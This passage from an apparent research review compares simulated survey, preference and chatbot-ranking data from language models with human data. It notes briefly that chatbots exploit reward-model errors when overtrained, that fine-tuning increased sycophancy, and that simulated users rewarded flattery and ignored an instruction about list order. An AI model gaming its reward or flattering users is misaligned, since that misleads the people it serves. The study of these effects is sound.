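Wang and colleagues also found that language models relied on the demographic label more than on the person's earlier answers. People with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own investments outside retirement accounts, such as stocks, than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. When the researchers swapped the profiles, the gap was 51 points if people were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points if they were grouped by their real income.

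The right label can make a large difference. In another part of their study, Jang and colleagues built personas from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents to a 2017 poll about completing two nuclear reactors. Before any discussion, the six models got the direction of the difference right in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where groups differed by more than five points, but their estimates of the shares within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

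Party is a likely reason the simulated reactor poll better matched the direction of differences between groups. On US election-survey questions, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found that ideology and party were the only traits that substantially reproduced the pattern of differences between human groups. The 640 census-based personas had no stated party. But the reactor poll also covered a single, much-debated issue, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of party.

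### Musical tastes: differences that are too large

Synthetic data can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the traits of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US arts survey and asked which of 17 music genres each person liked. They collected 60 answers per respondent, or 554,940 in total.

With other traits held constant, women in the survey were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, but the gap was about 56 points in the synthetic answers. White respondents were 11 points less likely than others to like hip-hop, and the synthetic gap was about 43 points. The synthetic gaps were mostly in the right direction. White respondents differed significantly from others on 16 genres, and the synthetic answers matched the direction for 14 of them. The difference disappeared for opera and reversed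 for pop.

Ma and colleagues suggest that language models learn such associations from text that describes opera as music for elites and hip-hop as music for young people. This could explain the contrast with South Korea, since far less text describes how graduates and people with little schooling differ in their views on recycling technology.

The average order of the genres was fairly accurate. Synthetic respondents liked 40 to 46% of the genres, compared with 24% for people, but all three models ranked classic rock first. Ordering the genres by the published shares gives a Kendall's tau of 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 and 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

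The researchers measured how strongly liking one genre was associated with liking another, and the synthetic associations were almost unrelated to the human ones, with a correlation of only 0.06 across all pairs of genres. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 in the human data and 0.61 in the synthetic data. The scale ignores direction, so the higher figure may mean that personas who liked one genre usually disliked the other. A festival using these answers to plan its program could get the most popular genres roughly right and still misjudge which ones share an audience.

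### Checks on the Korean result

Jang and colleagues repeated the two-option test with GPT-6-sol in several ways:

| Version | Average error, in points | Directions matched / reversed, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, temperature 0 | 31 | 49 / 51 |
| Temperature 1, five answers per persona | 31 | 44 / 64 |
| Neutral option added | 32 | 46 / 55 |
| Options labeled A and B | 29 | 54 / 54 |
| Separate rating for each policy | 36 | 28 / 33 |

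The separate ratings did worst because nearly all the personas supported both policies at least somewhat on seven of the eight questions. The temperature setting therefore does not explain the errors in the averages or the directions, although it may still affect variety within groups.

The problem also appeared in a test with 256 American personas and five questions from the Pew Research Center, where the average error was 33 points for GPT-6-sol and 28 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still had the same majority as the public on all five questions, so in this test it got the average order right but greatly overstated how much people agreed. For example, 95% of its personas chose the first position on abortion, compared with 61% of the public.

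The researchers turned reasoning off for all six models, so the study did not test whether reasoning would help. Other results suggest that it would not be enough. In the European study, the answers from GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, were still too concentrated. Kumagae and Kaneko found that more reasoning brought some models closer to the real population, but none did as well as the statistical model with links between questions.

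### Why reweighting cannot repair the answers

The Korean pool had equal numbers of personas in every demographic cell, unlike the real population. This could distort the group comparisons. For example, South Koreans with little schooling tend to be older than graduates, but in the pool they are not. A difference between education groups in the survey may therefore partly reflect age.

Reweighting corrects the mix by giving each cell its real share of the population. The estimated support for a policy is then

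support = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where w is a cell's share of the population and p is the share of its personas who choose the policy. The method changes only the w's. On climate technology, between 3% and 24% of the personas at each level of education chose solar and wind. Any mix of the four education levels therefore gives a result between 3% and 24%, while the human figure was 51%. Reweighting also cannot make the personas within a cell disagree more.

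When Jang and colleagues reweighted the answers to the four environmental questions, the average error within groups fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. The personas still reversed more group differences (49) than they matched (42). The researchers could not do the same for the birth-rate questions because they had no individual responses from that survey.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test, in which matching synthetic panels to population totals changed the average error by at most 0.15 points. Real polls have this limitation too. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

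*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts the synthetic answers directly. The correction uses part of a real survey to estimate how the synthetic error changes with age, then subtracts the estimated error from every group's answers. The real survey answers are already a sample of the population, so the corrected panel is worth using only if it gives better estimates than those answers alone.

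## Designs, purchases and paid tasks: what more information about the person adds

The Korean personas contained demographics and an invented life story, neither of which reveals much about a person's view of recycling technology. More relevant information might work better. Researchers have tried using a company's description of its product's audience, a shop's records of what its customers bought, and people's own explanations of their tastes.

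### Choosing between designs

In a preference test, a company shows people two or more versions of a screen, illustration or text and asks which they prefer. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, repeated 29 real tests with language models. The tests came from 29 different organizations using the online research platform UXtweak and had 78 tasks and 2,073 participants in total. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which helps companies recruit human participants, so their commercial interest is the opposite of Maier and colleagues'.

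In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received the same images and questions as the participants. The prompt described the whole audience, which the researchers call a mega-persona, and GPT-4.1 answered for 20 people at a time. The description covered age, gender, education and personality, plus anything the company had asked its participants about, such as their habits. If a test had no particular target audience, the researchers filled in general statistics. They then changed one setting at a time:

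| Version | Tasks with significantly different shares | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 44% | 0.93 |
| No details about the audience | 46% | almost identical |
| GPT-5.2, a reasoning model | 38% | no significant change |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.2 | 41% | 0.94 |
| One detailed persona per conversation | 91% | 0.28 |
| People | – | 0.86 |

Describing the audience made almost no difference. With about 71 people per test, only large errors would be statistically significant, such as an error of about 12 points in the synthetic share for a two-option task, so the tasks without a significant difference are not necessarily good matches.

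GPT-4.1 picked the same favorite as the participants in 53% of the tasks. Its answers covered an average of 2.59 different options per task, so there were probably many tasks with only two or three options. A random guess would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

The average rank agreement, which is the share of options that hold the same rank in both orders and not Kendall's tau, was also 0.53. A random order would again average 1/2 with two options and 1/3 with three. By either measure, the orders were on average not much better than guessing.

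GPT-5.2 found the favorite in 65% of the tasks. Kuric and colleagues treat this as no significant change, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement.

### When synthetic choices are too even

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread. If the k options have shares p₁ to pₖ, then

normalized entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)/ln k.

For two options, the human average of 0.86 corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. The main simulation's 0.93 corresponds to 65 to 35, and the 0.28 for separate personas to about 95 to 5. GPT-4.1's answers were therefore too evenly split when it answered for 20 people at once, and far too unanimous when it answered for one person at a time.

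The second fault is the familiar concentration of answers on a few options. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found an even stronger form of it when simulating where people would click first on a page. Separate personas chose an average of only 1.16 different places per task, with an entropy of 0.02.

Too much spread has a different cause. When a model writes 20 answers in a row, as with the batches of sushi rankings, it can balance them, and a prompt about a varied audience encourages it to include some supporters of every option. Kuric and colleagues suggest that the mega-persona did better than separate personas because of this expectation of diversity, not because the model understood people better. The same expectation would explain why lowering the temperature had no effect, since the most likely reply was already a varied list.

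Uncertainty about which option people prefer can also make a model's estimated shares too even. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that 80% of people prefer design A and that 80% prefer design B. Its best estimate of each design's share is 50%, even though it assigns no probability to an even split. The stated percentages that Liu and colleagues collected were also more even than people's answers.

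An even split can again look like a reasonable match. Kuric and colleagues measured the gap between human and synthetic shares by the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence described earlier, and found an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 72% of people prefer one of two designs, assuming a 50-50 split gives a distance of 0.19.

The danger for a designer is mistaking a clear favorite for one of several equally good options. The designer may then follow personal taste and see no reason to test the options on people.

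### From a description to a shopping history

A related experiment tested whether personas built from records of real behavior are better at choosing designs. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which one gets more clicks or subscriptions. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.90 for personas built from shopping data and 0.60 to 0.75 for those built from less relevant data. Personas built from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, for example, scored 0.65 on tests of clicks and 0.60 on tests of subscriptions.

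The pattern is plausible, since past purchases are a better guide to shopping than film reviews are. But there were only about 20 tests of each kind, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.65 is two tests.

These scores concern which version wins, and so only the average order. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026), a much larger experiment with Amazon reviewers, examined whether purchase histories also reproduce the variety of tastes. It compares personas for two open-weight language models with about 268,000 real users.

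To make the comparison, the researchers needed to describe people and personas in the same way. They trained a Bradley-Terry encoder, a network that gives each user a position in a space of preferences and their own set of Bradley-Terry scores for the products. Training adjusts the positions until the scores fit the users' known preferences, so users with similar tastes end up close together.

A persona has no reviews of its own, so the researchers had it react in writing to test products from different parts of the range. They turned these reactions into ratings using semantic similarity rating, the method Maier and colleagues applied to personal care products. The ratings determined the persona's position among the real users.

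Some personas were free-form, not based on a particular customer, while others were grounded in a real user's history. Grounding reduced FPD, a measure of the distance between the personas and the real population, by a factor of about 30. Yet the grounded personas covered only 4.6 to 9.4% of the real range of preferences.

### How a 30-fold gain can leave the spread unchanged

The abbreviation FPD suggests a Fréchet distance, which compares the centers and overall shapes of two clouds of points. If each person has just one coordinate, and the coordinates follow normal distributions, the squared distance is

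(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)².

Suppose real users have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while free-form personas have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations is 5² + 0.9² = 25.81. If grounding moves the personas' mean to 0.2 but leaves their standard deviation at 0.1, the sum falls to 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.85. That is a 30-fold improvement, although the personas are still as alike as before. This invented example shows how moving the personas' mean closer to that of real users can produce most of such a gain.

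Coverage measures something closer to variety. In the standard version, a circle around each real user extends to, say, the fifth-nearest other real user. Coverage is the share of real users with at least one persona inside their circle, so a coverage of 9.4% means that 90.6% of users had none.

Coverage also depends on the number of personas. With circles reaching to the fifth neighbor, a second sample of real users would cover about 97% of the first if the two were the same size, 38% if the second were a tenth of the size, and 5% if it were a hundredth. Low coverage is therefore clear evidence of missing variety only when the samples are similar in size.

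A second measure, the average cosine similarity of tastes, avoids most of this problem. It was 0.94 to 0.99 between personas in the same group and 0.56 to 0.68 between matched real users, so the personas were far too alike, regardless of how many there were.

Part of this concentration may come from semantic similarity rating. If the embedding step lost information here as it did in Maier and colleagues' study, it would push personas with different tastes towards the same position. The researchers could measure this effect by applying the same method to real customers' written reactions and checking whether those customers also bunch together.

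The personas' rank accuracy, which measures how well they order individual products, was 0.72 to 0.85. A persona can order many products correctly just by preferring popular ones, so these scores are less impressive than they look next to the coverage.

Making a model follow its persona more closely may not help. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) finds that models can score high on following personas by exaggerating them, moving people described as high or low in a trait to opposite ends of the scale. Fine-tuning a Qwen model to play characters reduced its population's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding attributes to personas made their behavior less varied in an evaluation that included judgments of how likable websites are.

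### Tastes in the person's own words

A purchase history shows what someone chose, but often not why. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 people to explain their preferences. The participants worked on Prolific, a website where people do surveys and other small tasks for pay. Each wrote a short paragraph advising a friend who would choose tasks for them, including what to avoid. One wanted nothing that required a microphone or webcam, and another avoided anything about animals after seeing upsetting material. The researchers paid a bonus for descriptions that matched the ranking the participant gave afterwards.

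The participants then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which took 5 to 45 minutes and paid $10 to $20 an hour. The tasks included puzzles, diaries and political surveys.

A language model turned each description into utilities, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944:

1. The person's top-ranked task gets a utility of 1.
2. The language model reads the description and picks the task that fits it worst, which gets a utility of 0.
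3. For every other task, the model considers a choice between doing that task for certain and entering a lottery. The lottery gives the best task with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.
4. The value of p at which the person would not mind either way is the task's utility.

If the model predicts that a person would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20-minute survey and a 70% chance of the best task, the survey has a utility of 0.7. The researchers asked about six tasks at a time because the model sometimes returned the wrong number of utilities for longer lists. Every prompt for a given person included the same best and worst tasks, which kept the utilities on one scale.

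These are verbalised scores, as in the sushi survey, but each list belongs to one person. The lottery also gives the numbers, such as a utility of 0.7, a definite meaning that a sushi score of 4 out of 5 lacks.

### A human ranking that is not the whole truth

Rusak and colleagues sorted the tasks by utility and compared that order with the person's own ranking. They left out the top task because it was first in both lists by design. The remaining 49 tasks make 1,176 pairs, and a random ordering reverses 588 of them on average. The language model's rankings reversed clearly fewer, so they contained information about the participants' rankings.

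Some of the remaining disagreement came from how participants ranked the tasks. The website showed the 50 tasks in random order, and most people moved their favorites to the top and left much of the rest where it was. Getting from the initial list to the final one required about 19 moves on average, while fully sorting a random list of 50 takes about 39. MBA students who ranked 31 company projects did the same, even though the ranking determined what they would work on for a semester.

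This limits how well any method can score. If someone carefully places 19 tasks at the top and leaves the other 31 in random order, even a perfect account of their tastes would order about half of the 465 pairs among those 31 differently. That alone gives a Kendall distance of about 0.20, excluding the top task.

Participants who made more moves had rankings closer to the language model's (a correlation of −0.38 between moves and distance). Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that their comparison understates the model's accuracy. Another possible explanation is that people who sort carefully write better descriptions.

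Two other things could make the predictions look more personal than they were. The prompt included the person's favorite task, which comes from the ranking itself. People may also broadly agree on some things, such as preferring higher pay, so a single ranking used for everyone could also beat a random one. These explanations would be separated by the test Baek and colleagues used for sushi, which checked whether personas matched their own person better than a random person. The sushi personas did not.

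### Assigning the tasks

The utilities were meant to help assign tasks when several people want the same one. Suppose two workers both give task A a utility of 1, but the first gives task B 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2. Assigning B to the first worker and A to the second gives a total utility of 1.9, while the reverse gives 1.2. Both workers rank A above B, so their rankings alone can't show which assignment is better.

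Rusak and colleagues simulated markets with 50 people and 50 tasks, in which each task could go to one person. They compared three methods:

- **Random serial dictatorship.** People take turns in random order, and each gets the highest task left on their own ranking.
- **Single application.** Each person applies for one task. If several people choose the same one, a random draw decides who gets it and the others get nothing.
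- **Hylland-Zeckhauser.** Everyone receives the same amount of artificial money to buy chances of getting tasks. Prices rise for popular tasks, and the language model's utilities determine what each person buys.

For each participant, the researchers built one market with the 49 people whose rankings were most similar and one with the 49 whose rankings were most different. When tastes differed, serial dictatorship usually gave people their first choice, and Hylland-Zeckhauser did slightly worse. When tastes were similar, Hylland-Zeckhauser gave more people a task near the top of their list than serial dictatorship did, whether measured by the utilities or by the participants' own rankings.

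Two days later, 704 participants returned to choose among the tasks the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had assigned each task. Choosing among three tasks is much easier than ranking 50, so these choices are a better test of what people want.

| Method | Source of the preferences | Chosen when tastes differed | Chosen when tastes were similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single application | Person's own choice | about 45% | about 30% |
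| Serial dictatorship | Person's own ranking | about 35% | most popular |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser | Language model's utilities | about 20% | below 35% |

Hylland-Zeckhauser became more popular under competition, but serial dictatorship remained more popular, even with rankings that people had left unfinished. These choices support a weaker claim than the one Rusak and colleagues make, which is that people prefer the matches based on the language model when competition is high.

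The experiment also changes both the source of the preferences and the method of assignment at once. Running serial dictatorship again with the language model's rankings would isolate the value of the written descriptions. The single application also complicates the comparison, because some people got no task from it and had only two options.

The descriptions have a practical advantage over rankings because a language model can apply "no webcam" to any new task, whereas a ranking of 50 tasks does not directly cover a 51st. If the resulting assignments are nearly as good, a marketplace with thousands of changing jobs could save its users a lot of sorting.

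### What each kind of information adds

The studies of designs, purchases and paid tasks looked at different matches:

| Information in the prompt | Average order | Spread | Individual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the audience | Close to guessing | Too even in batches, too narrow with separate personas | Not tested |
| Purchase history | Personas much closer to the population overall | Far too narrow | Mostly correct order, possibly from general popularity |
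| Own words and favorite task | Not tested | Not tested | Better than random orderings |

They also used different models and items, so they cannot establish which information helps most. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzing answers that GPT-4.1 had given as each of 1,728 Americans, with varying amounts of information from the person's earlier surveys. The questions asked for ratings and similar answers, not rankings, but we can still draw the same distinction between what people prefer on average and how one person differs from that average.

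If people rate a product 60 on average and Ann rates it 80, her deviation is +20. Ahn and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in these deviations the predictions explained. The accuracy figures below measure how close the predictions were to the answers themselves, and cover a slightly larger set of questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites these figures from the original study.

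| Information about the person | Accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 2.19% |
| Full survey record | 74.8% | 4.44% |

Random answers had an accuracy of 62.9%, so most of the gain over chance came without any information about the person. The full record doubled the share of deviations explained, but the share was still small. Predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than the language model. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, but none of the six reported this baseline.

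People's inconsistency explains only part of the failure. When a related survey asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, while the language model's predictions explained 5.28%. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers.

The records also contained more information than the language model used. Using the same records as in the table, a conventional statistical model explained 9.0% of the deviations, twice as much as GPT-4.1. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question.

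Fine-tuning on human answers made the model's predictions nearly as varied as people's answers, but less informative about who would give which answer. The typical standard deviation of the predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure, while the part of the variation that the model correctly predicted from a person's tastes on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained better individual predictions from a long-running German household survey. They simulated 500 people with three open-weight models and tested them on 183 questions left out of the prompt. The best correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.59, compared with about 0.20 in the American study. One likely reason is that the German survey covers work, family and household equipment, and Wang and colleagues found that language models predict people's circumstances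 better than their attitudes.

When the prompt included all the available information, all three models were more accurate with a person's past answers in their original form than with a written summary. Adding more answers improved accuracy, but the gains were small once the prompt covered the most varied 75% of the questions. A company with long customer records could therefore save money by including only the more informative answers.

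The relevance of the information about a person to the question probably matters more than its length. In the survey where people answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues compared ten questions about support for policies with 29 on other subjects. People's stable, question-specific tastes accounted for about half of the variation in both sets. The language model recovered 13.4 percentage points of it on the policy questions and 0.4 on the others.

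## Replies from AI systems: rankings by people and by simulated users

AI developers use people's rankings of chatbot replies to fit reward models, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If a language model supplies the rankings instead, any error in them can carry over into the reward model and affect the replies every user gets. Fitting a single reward model requires only people's average preferences, but adapting a chatbot to each user also requires individual preferences.

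### Thirteen annotators and added noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the workers who compare replies with cheaper simulated annotators, so that researchers could test training methods before paying for human choices. Its 13 simulated annotators used three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003) with different prompts. Two of the prompts stated a preference, one for long replies and one for short ones.

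The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Some single GPT-4 prompts agreed slightly more often, at up to 68%, but a single prompt's answers were much more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured this by comparing one choice with the majority of three others from the same source. People disagreed with the majority 35% of the time, the 13 simulated annotators 26% and a single GPT-4 prompt 10%.

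To add variability for training, the researchers replaced half of the simulated choices with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of all choices. If the annotators prefer reply A with probability p, the new probability is

0.25 + 0.5p.

This is Chawla and colleagues' coin-flip mixture with α = 0.5. It turns a 90% preference into 70%, so the majority still prefers the same reply. Like the higher temperature in the Zurich test, the noise adds disagreement without creating groups with different tastes.

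The added variability made the simulation reproduce a problem that also occurred with human choices. If training pushes a chatbot too far towards high reward scores, the chatbot begins to exploit errors in the reward model, and its replies get worse. The single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce this decline, so a developer relying on that prompt would have trained for too long.

The simulation also ranked 11 chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Among the chatbots the researchers had trained, the correlation was 0.94.

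But the most realistic annotators did not produce the best training data. The table shows how often people preferred each chatbot's replies to those of text-davinci-003.

| Source of the training choices | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 annotators with noise | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Realistic noise helps a developer predict how a training method will behave, but it only makes the data worse for training a chatbot that people will use.

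### Users built from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, created simulated users with varied tastes. Each user's score for a reply is a weighted average of the scores from ten existing reward models, with weights chosen at random for that user. Shi's method for the sushi data has the same structure, but Shi learned the weights from real rankings.

The researchers had 1,000 of these users choose among eight replies to each prompt. One reply won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead gave one reward model 500 written personas, one reply won a majority for close to 90% of the prompts, so the choices were again concentrated.

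Simulated users can vary more without resembling people more, so Zollo and colleagues tested the resemblance by asking their simulated users the opinion-poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated users scored 0.839 against the US public. Against selected demographic groups, they scored 0.81 to 0.84, while text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70.

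However, text-davinci-003's answers are so concentrated that a varied population can easily outscore it. OpenAI's ada, a small early model, scored 0.79 to 0.83 for the same groups. The polls also covered subjects such as hiring and hobbies, so they cannot show whether the users judge chatbot replies as people do. Zollo and colleagues intended their users for testing personalization methods and do not claim that the users depict people faithfully.

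### Four chatbots, 530 people and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the same ranking experiment with real and simulated users. The 530 participants were born in 52 countries and had taken part in PRISM, a 2023 study in which 1,500 people rated chatbot replies. They had also described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. In 2025 they returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

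- The generic chatbot was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.
- The pooled chatbot was the same model after fine-tuning on the PRISM ratings.
- The personalized chatbot had similar fine-tuning, but training also produced a short numerical code for each person, which the chatbot received with that person's messages.
- The prompted chatbot was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt described the person.

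Each participant completed four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four chatbots and picked the best reply. They then continued the four conversations side by side for at least two minutes and ranked the chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate every participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of the AI they wanted. It told GPT-4o to rank the chatbots by personal preference alone and not to let their order influence the ranking. There were two main versions:

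- In the reading version, the simulated user read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots.
- In the chatting version, the simulated user received the subject of the round and held its own conversations, in short, casual messages, before ranking the chatbots. The number of turns matched the participant's.

### Three analyses of the same rankings

The researchers analyzed the human rankings with three related methods. A conditional logit uses only the top choice, while a rank-ordered logit and a Plackett-Luce model use the whole ranking.

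The rank-ordered logit and the Plackett-Luce model are the same model written differently. If a chatbot's coefficient in the logit is β, its Plackett-Luce weight relative to the generic chatbot is e^β. But the logit can include other information about each conversation. Kirk and colleagues used this to adjust for technical errors, while for the Plackett-Luce fit they left out the rounds with errors.

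| Chatbot | Top choice, relative to generic | Rank-ordered logit, relative to generic | Plackett-Luce weight | Plackett-Luce weight, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| Pooled | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.36 |
| Generic | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The rank-ordered logit and the Plackett-Luce fit nearly agree, as expected. The top choices alone favor the two fine-tuned chatbots more strongly than these fits do. If people chose exactly as Plackett-Luce assumes, the top choices and the full rankings would give about the same ratios, so the assumption holds only roughly. People may have ordered the lower places less carefully, as Rusak and colleagues' participants did with paid tasks.

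The weights also show how much people disagreed. The most probable ordering (personalized, pooled, generic, prompted) has a probability of 0.31 × 0.30/0.69 × 0.22/0.39, or 7.6%, compared with 4.2% if the rankings were random.

### The average order

The researchers fitted Plackett-Luce models to the simulated rankings and compared the weights with those from the human rankings. They also tried a version in which each simulated user had a chat that began with the participant's real opening message.

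| Simulated users | Order of the chatbots | Correlation with human weights | Typical error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Pooled, personalized, generic, prompted | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Chatting | Personalized, pooled, generic, prompted | 0.98 | 0.012 |
| Chatting, real opening message | Personalized, pooled, prompted, generic | 0.95 | 0.018 |

The typical error is the root mean square difference. Random rankings would give every chatbot a weight of 0.25, for an error of about 0.058, so all three versions did much better than chance.

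The reading version's swap of the top two chatbots means little, because people preferred the personalized chatbot to the pooled one with a probability of 51%, and the 95% interval of 49 to 53% includes an even split. The last version's swap of the bottom two is a clearer mistake, because people preferred the generic chatbot to the prompted one with a probability of 57%.

The average order was also easy to reproduce, because ranking the chatbots by the length of their first replies would have matched the human order, except for a tie at the top. These replies averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned chatbots, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. When the researchers adjusted the human top choices for length, the advantage of both fine-tuned chatbots over the generic one fell to 1.19, and the gap between the prompted and generic chatbots disappeared. This adjustment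 may overcorrect, because people may also talk for longer with a chatbot they like.

### First in the list

The simulated users did not follow the instruction to ignore the order of the chatbots. If position had no effect, each place in the list would contain the favorite 25% of the time.

| Rankings by | First-listed chatbot ranked best | Last-listed chatbot ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
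| Simulated users, reading | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated users, chatting | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The researchers shuffled the chatbots in every round, so this position bias did not favor any one of them. But it spread the first places more evenly, which made the simulated users' fitted weights more equal. The human weights are also fairly equal because people disagree. Part of the close match between the two sets of weights may therefore come from position bias having the same effect as human disagreement.

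### Individual rankings

To test how well the simulated rankings matched individual people's, Kirk and colleagues compared each one with the ranking the corresponding participant gave in the same round. As an upper limit, they compared the participants' rankings with the scores from 0 to 100 that the same people gave the same conversations. The second row of the table is calculated from the human Plackett-Luce weights.

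| Prediction | Kendall's tau | Favorite correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Average human order for everyone | 0.18 | 31% |
| Simulated user, chatting | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, reading | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Participant's own scores | 0.57 | 68.8% |

If people prefer one chatbot to another with probability p, always predicting that preference contributes 2p − 1 to tau. Averaging this over the six pairs gives a baseline tau of 0.18. This baseline has an advantage because it uses the chatbots' identities and people's rankings of them. Still, it shows that the chatting version's small improvement over chance is not evidence of knowledge about individuals.

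The version that read the conversations did better than the baseline, particularly at identifying the participant's favorite. The participant's messages could include thanks, complaints or a request for a better answer. Repeating the test with the same conversations but another participant's profile would show whether the persona contributed anything.

The upper limit is too strict for the chatting version. Participants scored and ranked the same conversations within minutes, while the chatting version ranked new ones. The participants themselves might have ranked the chatbots differently after four new conversations.

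In a later experiment, He, Qi and colleagues (2026, *PERSONAJUDGE*) asked 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators then watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. Each prompt to the language model contained one to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with their explanations or a record of how they had used the website.

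The examples improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same language model without them. This was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, so a typical gain would be smaller. Explanations helped most, and the website records often made the predictions worse. People who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the consensus were harder to simulate. Individual predictions would be most useful for these people, since predicting the consensus already works for the others.

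### What the simulated users rewarded

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the chatbots' messages in each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant flattery and excessive agreement, and relationship-seeking meant behaving like a friend. The table shows how much one more point, or 100 more characters of text, multiplied the odds of being ranked best, with the other traits held constant. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from people.

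| Trait | People | Simulated, reading | Simulated, chatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.32* |
| Relationship-seeking | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.95* |
| Specificity | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| Opinionatedness | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Length, per 100 characters | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.12* |

Both people and simulated users preferred long replies, though the chatting version's preference was slightly weaker than people's. Dubois and colleagues had also found that workers and simulated annotators preferred longer replies. The chatting version rewarded sycophancy somewhat more than people did and did not reward friendliness.

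Fine-tuning on the human ratings made the chatbots more sycophantic by 0.5 points. Training on rankings from simulated users that reward sycophancy more strongly could increase it further, although Kirk and colleagues did not train a chatbot on them.

The simulated users also held different conversations from people. They were more sycophantic towards the chatbots, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for people. They favored general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only people raised abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The simulated users' conversations were also much more alike from one user to the next. The chatbots gave them more opinionated and more specific replies, so the chatting version ranked replies of a kind that people saw less often.

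When people became more sycophantic, the fine-tuned chatbots tended to do the same in their next reply. With simulated users, the chatbots became less sycophantic instead. A developer testing only with simulated users would miss the increase seen with people.

### Fifteen thousand rankings from one judge

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) examines whose ratings should train a chatbot. Sortition is the random selection of a panel that resembles the population, as for a citizens' assembly. PRISM's raters did not resemble US adults, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four versions of the data: all 1,394 raters, the same raters weighted by their chance of selection for a panel, one selected panel of 145, and PRISM's own US sample of 230.

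The comparison of these four chatbots and the original model used 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five replies to each question five times, with the replies in a new random order each time. This produced 15,000 rankings, none of them made by people.

Sana and colleagues fitted the Plackett-Luce model to the complete rankings and the Bradley-Terry model to 30,000 pairwise choices derived from them. Both scores in the table are logarithms of the weights.

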